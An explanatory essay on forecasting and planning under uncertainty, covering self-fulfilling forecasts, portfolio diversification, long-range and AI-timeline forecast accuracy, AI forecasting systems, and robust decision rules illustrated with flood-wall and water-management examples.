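Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast that a bank will fail can affect the outcome, because customers who hear it may withdraw their money. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true (Biggs, 2011, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*). Other forecasts can make themselves false. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers may switch to it and fill it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) attributes the difference to how people respond to one another. Customers join a bank run because they expect others to withdraw their money, while drivers avoid a road if they expect others to take it.

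In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions necessarily invalidate published economic forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that they do not. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. Let f be the published forecast, as a share between 0 and 1, and R(f) the outcome after people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if

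R(f) = f.

At f = 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at f = 1 it can't be higher. If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the outcome must equal the forecast for some f from 0 to 1.

Suppose a city publishes a forecast, f, each morning of the share of commuters who will drive across a bridge, and the actual share is 0.8 − 0.6f. If the city predicts 20%, 68% of commuters cross, and if it predicts 80%, only 32% do. A forecast of 50% comes true, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Now suppose all the commuters cross if the forecast is 50% or less and none do if it is higher. No forecast can be right, because any forecast up to 50% leads to an actual share of 100%, and any higher forecast leads to 0%.

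Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it, because, as Palacio-Vera points out, this requires knowing people's whole reaction to the forecast, including how far they believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to an economy with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. A correct forecast can also be harmful. Forecasts of calm and of panic at the same bank may each come true, and the forecast of panic would do harm by coming true.

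In the first bridge example, between 20% and 80% of commuters cross whatever the city publishes, and that range could be enough to decide how many lanes to open. For the bank, the range extends from hardly any withdrawals to a full run, so it is little help. Knowing why runs happen is more useful, since it suggests a remedy such as guaranteeing deposits.

### When precise calculations do worse than a crude rule

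When people can't get the exact inputs a formula needs, they often use their best estimates instead. Research on investment shows how badly this can work. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz derived the best way to divide money among assets for an investor who cares only about the average return and how much it varies. His formula requires the expected return of each asset, its variance, and how closely it moves with every other asset. With 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 350 numbers. The crude alternative is to put an equal share into each asset, which economists call the 1/N rule.

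DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with Markowitz's method and 13 refinements of it, many of which try to correct for estimation errors. For each month in seven sets of market data, they estimated the inputs from the previous 60 or 120 months, calculated the portfolio, and recorded its return in the following month, a design described in their working paper, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006). One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A higher ratio is better.

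| Monthly data | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz from past data | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value | 0.54 | −0.00 | 0.18 |

The formula easily beats the equal split when its inputs are known with hindsight, so the theory is sound, but it loses when they are estimated from past data. None of the 14 methods was consistently better than the equal split across the datasets.

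DeMiguel and colleagues give an example with two assets. Both have a true expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so they move almost exactly together. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula sets the two weights in proportion to

9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

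Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 635% and −535%. To follow the formula, the investor must bet more than five times her wealth against the second asset to buy more of the first. Her true expected return is still 8%, but the small error has raised the standard deviation from 20% to about 26%.

DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the optimising methods would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data, and records covering centuries would mostly describe companies and markets that no longer exist.

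Later researchers have defended optimisation. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) describes a 2012 reply by Kirby and Ostdiek, who found that Markowitz's method beat the equal split on most of the original datasets when both had the same expected return. In Chinese shares, optimised portfolios remained profitable after trading costs if bets against assets were ruled out. But *Measuring the risk or reducing it, that is the question* (2026) lists several recent studies that again favour the equal split. The original result is still a valid warning about noisy estimates, but it doesn't show that optimisation always fails.

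The equal split also rests on an implicit estimate that the assets are roughly interchangeable. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) shows that an equal split has the lowest possible risk exactly when each asset's variance and its covariances with all the others add up to the same total. Many real datasets come close to meeting this condition. A government bond and shares in a new mining company do not, so an investor who splits her money equally between them could take on far more risk than she wants. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof that a cautious optimiser moves towards the equal split as its inputs become less certain.

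Investors can also keep the estimates that the data support and drop the rest. In the working paper, errors in estimating expected returns did much more damage than errors in estimating how the assets move together. The optimising method with the best Sharpe ratios chose the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk, ignoring expected returns and not allowing bets against any asset.

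## How accurate have long-range forecasts been, including those about AI?

Long-range forecasts are hard to assess because few people have kept records good enough to score, and someone who forecasts 25 years ahead may have retired before anyone can check. In the best study of such forecasts, specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than other educated people did, but were no better at predicting changes to borders. Forecasts about AI have mostly covered shorter periods, and AI has usually progressed faster than the forecasters expected.

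### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to learn from past forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The foundation uses forecasts when it makes grants and wanted to know how far to trust them, but it learned little from the past ones.

Many long-range forecasts were too vague to judge reliably. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000 is more precise, but researchers who tried to check it still had to guess, because their sources had no figures for that year.

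The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has judged well if she was 50% confident in them and badly if she was 90% confident. A high success rate isn't impressive if the questions were easy, so a fair test compares the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the recent trend. Few of the old exercises allow that comparison. Many forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody had a definite plan to check their answers.

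### Tetlock's 25-year test

The psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote questions that avoid most of these problems. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports on answers that he collected in 1988 and 1997 but could not fully score until 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 countries and other actors was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, plus 40 about secessions and border changes. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly but do change. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

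He used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability given, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The last column below shows the score from using the overall frequency of change as the probability for every question, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

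| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the others without predicting danger everywhere. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the rest. This may be because a weapons programme takes years and leaves traces that a specialist can follow. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. As the forecast period lengthened, errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

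Many forecasters raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. If a change has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Most people who gave a probability of at least 10% for five years gave lower probabilities for the later periods than this formula implies. Averaging many forecasters' answers improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

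This evidence is encouraging but limited. Tetlock had few forecasters, and they spent about a minute on each country. He had also picked subjects on which he thought long-range forecasters might succeed, and the period turned out to be fairly calm.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave 11% on average and the others 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists have better scores, but a single attack would have reversed the ranking. Their estimates for the next 100 years were almost the same, 40% and 42%, so knowing who has been more accurate so far does not narrow the estimate.

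### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions about world events. Participants had the chance to persuade one another, but the two groups remained far apart. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 6%, and the median superforecaster at about 1%.

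The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. AI surprised both groups. The table shows the probabilities they gave to outcomes that happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
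| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the true figure was about 10,000. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

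Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no good evidence that it beat extending the trend.

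The organisers found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on every long-term risk examined. The resolved questions therefore give no reason to prefer the experts' 6% estimate for extinction to the superforecasters' 1%, or the reverse. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

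### What AI researchers and expert panels expected

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

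The wording of the question changes the date even more. In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the answer was 2098. That is 56 years after the date for machines that do every task better than people, although such machines could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between two wordings in the 2023 survey. A planner who quoted only one of these dates would hide much of the researchers' uncertainty.

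The researchers also became more worried that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate of the chance of this rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Portfolio points out that these estimates are judgments about something without precedent, so no count of past cases supports them. Only 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

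The respondents were badly wrong about mathematics. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

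The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them giving at most 30% and another quarter at least 81%.

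Todd, who is on the panel, compared its forecasts and his own with later results. One question was about an AI's time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Most panellists expected the horizon for 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in 2030, but it had already scored 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

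Forecasts made a year ahead have a better record. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 421 people's survey forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were somewhat too high on a programming test (88% forecast, 81% actual) and far too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). They expected three leading AI companies to have revenue of $16 billion a year, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, but they were no more accurate about 2025 than the rest.

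The blog Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations for why forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. One is that progress on different AI tasks tends to speed up or slow down together, so dozens of wrong forecasts may amount to one mistake. If so, moving every AI date earlier could overcorrect. Others suspect a lasting problem with method. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which may work badly for AI. Forecasters who extended a few broad trends have done better there. A few more years of results should help to distinguish between these explanations.

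### AI 2027 and its model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, AI goes from automating all programming to far surpassing people at everything during 2027.

Several newspapers took 2027 as *AI 2027*'s confident prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the mode, the most likely year. The median, the year by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened, was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his colleague Eli Lifland. The mode and median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and the years after 2030 a combined 60%. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks the event will probably come after 2030.

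A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the calculations behind the scenario in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One of the project's methods extended METR's time horizons until they reached the level of a "superhuman coder". The forecasters put about 40% of their probability on a curve along which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together with it take

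4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

Infinitely many steps fit into a limited time, as in Lorenz's theory of weather errors, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever the starting horizon. When one reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

Titotal found little evidence for this particular curve, although the project could defend it as a short-term approximation, and the model switches to another method once AI passes a set threshold. METR's data showed faster progress in 2024 and 2025, which could equally mean a one-time boost or a new steady rate. The model also treated the starting horizon and the 10% figure as exactly known, so its range of dates understated the uncertainty.

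Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, accepted parts of it and revised the model. The AI Futures Project has since replaced that model, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists disagreement about the shape of the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. Rapid progress since 2025 does not show that titotal's objections were wrong, because a poorly supported model can still produce a nearly correct date.

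The scenario's predictions can be scored separately from the model. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but scores on a programming test were 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. By August 2026 the project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. The scenario had also described the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the project saw no sign of this.

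These percentages depend on how the scorers combine very different measures. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scorers were also grading their own work. Still, Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

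### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of its changes of mind, but its dates refer to three different milestones. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would keep using for software engineering even if it had to dismiss all its human engineers to do so. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would rather have working alone than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The project defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The table gives the date by which each forecaster thought the milestone had a 50% chance of arriving. The last row instead gives the year in which both now think the milestone will probably arrive.

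| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates for AGI later during 2025. Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario, and Lifland was responding to corrections in the old model and early results from its replacement. Their earlier changes had been much larger. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027.

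In spring 2026 they moved their dates earlier again, mainly because AI's programming ability had grown faster than they expected. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AGI moved earlier by about a year and a half. Comparing Kokotajlo's December 2030 date for AGI with his mid-2028 date for an Automated Coder would overstate the change, because an Automated Coder should arrive before AGI.

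The latest revision followed a METR report of 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

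An outcome with a 4% chance sometimes happens, but the surprise could also mean that the model's range was too narrow or that METR's estimate is too high. Outsiders can't easily judge the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company withheld the most important evidence as proprietary. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is deeply worried about rapid progress, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

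The project's different calculations broadly agree. Simple extrapolations put a Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the full model gives a median of February 2027 using only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure. This agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because several of the methods use recent data from the same company, and some use people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. Anyone planning around the project's dates since April 2025 would have had to revise their plan repeatedly.

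### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026 AI systems caught up with skilled human forecasters on ordinary questions about current events. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity on its ForecastBench test, meaning that the scores were statistically indistinguishable (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). People may still have a small lead in some settings. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported in September that professional forecasters beat AI systems in a separate Metaculus tournament. Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens recent contests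 to exhibition matches.

Most of these systems combine an ordinary language model with a program that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It read web pages, split the work among several copies of itself and gave a 7% chance after five minutes. It explained that several difficult things must all succeed, including the biology, the clinical trials and public acceptance. This reasoning is sensible, but nobody can score the forecast for many years.

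Planners often need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if they adopt a policy. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there think AI has since improved but is still worse than the best human forecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a planner what a policy would cause. For example, voters may tend to remove a government when the economy is already weak. The forecast "if the opposition wins, the economy will do badly" may then be correct even if the opposition would do no damage. Nobody can rerun a real election to check, so the institute is testing AI on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results.

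AI forecasters, like human ones, have found AI hard to predict. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI appears to have solved one in September.

Tetlock's study, which tested human forecasters, is almost the only good evidence on how accurate forecasts are decades ahead. Developers can already test an AI's forecasts of recent events by giving it only information from before those events. A 25-year test of the same kind would require an AI that knew nothing about the past 25 years.

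## How can a plan be chosen when no single forecast is trusted?

Planners who do not trust any single forecast can compare their options across several possible futures. Suppose a riverside town must choose between no flood wall, a medium wall and a high wall. Its engineers say the worst flood of the next fifty years could bring low, middle or high water, but they can't agree on how likely each one is. The table shows the total cost of construction and flood damage for each option, in millions of pounds.

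| Option | Low water | Middle water | High water |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Medium wall | 30 | 30 | 110 |
| High wall | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Each option is the cheapest in one of the three futures, so the town can't immediately eliminate any option. It needs a rule for choosing, and its choice depends heavily on which rule it uses.

### Worst cases, regret and acceptable results

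One rule, from Abraham Wald, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst costs are £200 million with no wall, £110 million with the medium wall and £70 million with the high wall, so the town builds the high wall. The rule ignores any probabilities the town has, so the town would still pay £70 million for the high wall even if everyone agreed that the chance of high water was one in a million.

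Leonard Savage suggested a different rule in 1951. The town works out each option's regret in each future, which is how much more it would pay than with the best option for that future. It then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. In high water, for example, the medium wall costs £110 million and the high wall £70 million, so the medium wall's regret is £40 million.

| Option | Regret in low water | Regret in middle water | Regret in high water | Maximum regret |
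|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 30 | 130 | 130 |
| Medium wall | 30 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| High wall | 70 | 40 | 0 | 70 |

Under this rule, the town builds the medium wall. The rule treats money wasted on an unnecessary wall the same as money lost to a flood.

If the town is willing to use probabilities, it can choose the option with the lowest expected cost. At equal odds, the expected costs are about £87 million with no wall, £57 million with the medium wall and £70 million with the high wall, so it would build the medium wall. If low, middle and high water have chances of 70%, 20% and 10%, the expected costs become £32 million, £38 million and £70 million, so it would build nothing. Assigning equal odds is a strong claim about the river, even for people who know nothing about it, because it gives high water a one-in-three chance.

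The town could also set a standard and choose the option that meets it in the widest range of futures, a rule that planners call robust satisficing. Suppose the town can't afford more than £100 million. The high wall meets that standard in all three futures and the other options in only two, so the town builds the high wall. If it can afford £120 million, the medium wall also meets the standard in all three, and the town needs another reason to choose between them, such as the medium wall's lower cost in two of the futures. With a limit of £60 million, the high wall doesn't meet the standard in any future. Because the choice depends on the limit, the rule makes most sense when there is an independent reason for the limit, such as the most that the town can borrow.

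The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" to describe people who look at options one at a time and save effort by stopping at the first that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that planners who compare all their options side by side don't save this effort, so robust satisficing needs a different defence.

### When experts give different odds

In *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler analysed a rule for people with imprecise probabilities, represented by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected result under every distribution in the set, then chooses the option whose worst expected result is best.

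Suppose one hydrologist gives the three water levels odds of 70%, 20% and 10%, and another gives them equal odds. Across the two forecasts, the highest expected cost is £87 million with no wall, £57 million with the medium wall and £70 million with the high wall, so the town chooses the medium wall. Then a third hydrologist gives high water a 60% chance and the other levels 20% each. This raises the highest expected cost to £132 million with no wall and £78 million with the medium wall, but it stays at £70 million with the high wall, so the town switches to the high wall.

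A larger set makes the rule more cautious. If the set contains one distribution, the town minimises expected cost. If it contains every possible distribution, including one in which high water is certain, the rule is the same as Wald's.

The rule also fits the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn. A bet on black could have no chance of winning, so the rule ranks it below a bet on red, which has a known chance of 1/3. A bet on red or yellow could have a chance as low as 1/3, so the rule ranks it below a bet on black or yellow, which has a known chance of 2/3.

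In the flood example, one hydrologist was enough to change the town's decision, and another fifty who agreed with that one would have made no difference. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives the most extreme distributions too much influence. Suppose two tax policies do equally well at both extremes, but one does much better in moderate cases. The rule gives no reason to prefer it. They think a good rule should depend on how widely a plan succeeds across the set.

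### How a rejected option can change the choice

Comparing regrets has the odd consequence that a rejected option can change which of the others is chosen. Suppose the engineers propose a fourth option, a barrage with turbines. It would cost £120 million in low or middle water but only £20 million in high water, when the turbines would earn much more. Its maximum regret is £120 million, so the town won't choose it. But the barrage reduces the lowest possible cost in high water from £70 million to £20 million, which raises the medium wall's maximum regret from £40 million to £90 million. The high wall's maximum regret is still £70 million, so the town switches from the medium wall to the high wall, although neither wall's costs have changed.

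Such reversals can't happen under the worst-case rule, expected cost or a fixed standard, because each option's score then depends only on its own costs. Mogensen and Thorstad see them as a reason not to define a satisfactory result in terms of regret, although planners often do. In their 2003 book, Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret because officials want choices that will not look foolish later when compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding reversals matters much more.

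They also argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have had zero regret. People would still call the result a catastrophe, because it would be terrible by any fixed standard.

### Robust Decision Making

RAND's Robust Decision Making (RDM) extends such comparisons to hundreds or thousands of futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, rather than predicting the future and then looking for the best plan.

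Their example is a plan that the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, made in 2005. The agency intended to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, but had not considered climate change. RAND began helping it re-examine the plan in 2007.

The first step in RDM is to list the uncertainties, the options, the models that connect actions with results, and the measures of success. Here, the uncertainties included the future climate, the price of imported water, and whether the agency would meet its recycling goals. The agency counted its plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate.

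The analysts then run each option through many futures. RAND tested the 2005 plan on 200 combinations of assumptions, and it failed in about 120 of them.

Next, they search the results for the conditions that lead to failure. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered. Costs were high when rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan generally did fairly well.

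Finally, the analysts revise the plan and test it again. Checking the same plan every five years, and acting if supply fell too far behind demand, reduced the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to expand recycling and the storage of surplus water, which reduced the failures to 25. Adopting every proposed improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

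In an earlier application, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should rely on a carbon tax alone to reduce greenhouse gas emissions or also subsidise cleaner technology. Lempert still uses this example to explain the method in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025). The case for a subsidy is that early buyers show others how well a new technology works and can help lower its price, but don't consider these benefits to others when deciding whether to buy.

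Robalino and Lempert built a model of many producers who choose between energy technologies and learn from one another. For some of its 30 uncertain inputs, the evidence supported only a range, so they used a search algorithm to find a varied set of 1,611 plausible combinations, each representing a possible future. Every combination reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000, but the emissions they projected for the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten.

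Doing nothing and using subsidies alone performed consistently worse than the other two policies, so Robalino and Lempert focused on comparing taxes alone with taxes plus subsidies. They measured each policy's regret in terms of world economic output. Taxes alone did better if climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily. The combined policy did better in most other cases, and its regret was fairly small even where taxes alone did better. This first comparison had varied only the most important inputs, so they then searched across the remaining inputs for futures that would overturn their conclusion, but found none.

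This search covered only futures that the model could produce. RDM can reveal that a plan depends on an unnoticed assumption, but it can't test the effect of a technology or political change that the model leaves out.

### A recent test on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people, and several of the agreements that govern its two main reservoirs expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that runs the dams, describes how it compared new rules in *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026). It tested each proposed set of rules in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs.

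The agency defined robustness as the percentage of futures in which a plan meets a goal. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month from 2027 to 2060. An algorithm then searched for the feature of the river's flow that best predicted failure. Under one plan, called Supply Driven, the lake would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so a repeat of that drought would probably make the plan miss this goal.

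That finding is more useful than a bare percentage, because anyone can compare it with the historical record and their own expectations. Even so, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) reported in July that the seven states that share the river had not reached a consensus after four years of talks. The agency proposed a ten-year framework in which officials would normally write operating rules for two years at a time. It also warned that in the driest futures, even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries might not stabilise the reservoirs.

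### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim proposed another way to find robust plans, called info-gap theory. An analyst starts with a best guess and a minimum acceptable result, then works out how wrong the guess could be before each option falls short. She chooses the option that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the town's best guess is that low, middle and high water have chances of 70%, 20% and 10%, and it wants an expected cost of at most £50 million. It is sure about the 20% but not about how the rest divides between low and high water. If h is the chance of high water, the expected costs in millions of pounds are

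no wall: 12 + 200h

medium wall: 30 + 80h.

Without a wall, the town meets its standard as long as h is no more than 19%. With the medium wall, h can be as high as 25%. The best guess of h can therefore be 15 percentage points too low with the medium wall, but only 9 without a wall, so the town builds the medium wall. If the best guess is right, this costs £6 million more than having no wall, which the town accepts in return for the larger margin of error. The high wall costs £70 million whatever h is, and never meets the standard.

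Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, argues that info-gap is a simple case of Wald's worst-case rule, and that its measure of robustness was already well known as the "radius of stability". His main objection is that it measures robustness locally, outward from the best guess. Under deep uncertainty that guess may be very poor, so the analyst has little reason to give special importance to the possibilities nearest to it.

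Suppose another option would fail only if the chance of high water were between 14% and 16%. It tolerates an error of 4 percentage points from the best guess of 10%, so it ranks below both no wall and the medium wall. Yet it would meet the standard at every other probability, including 60%, where the other two would fail badly.

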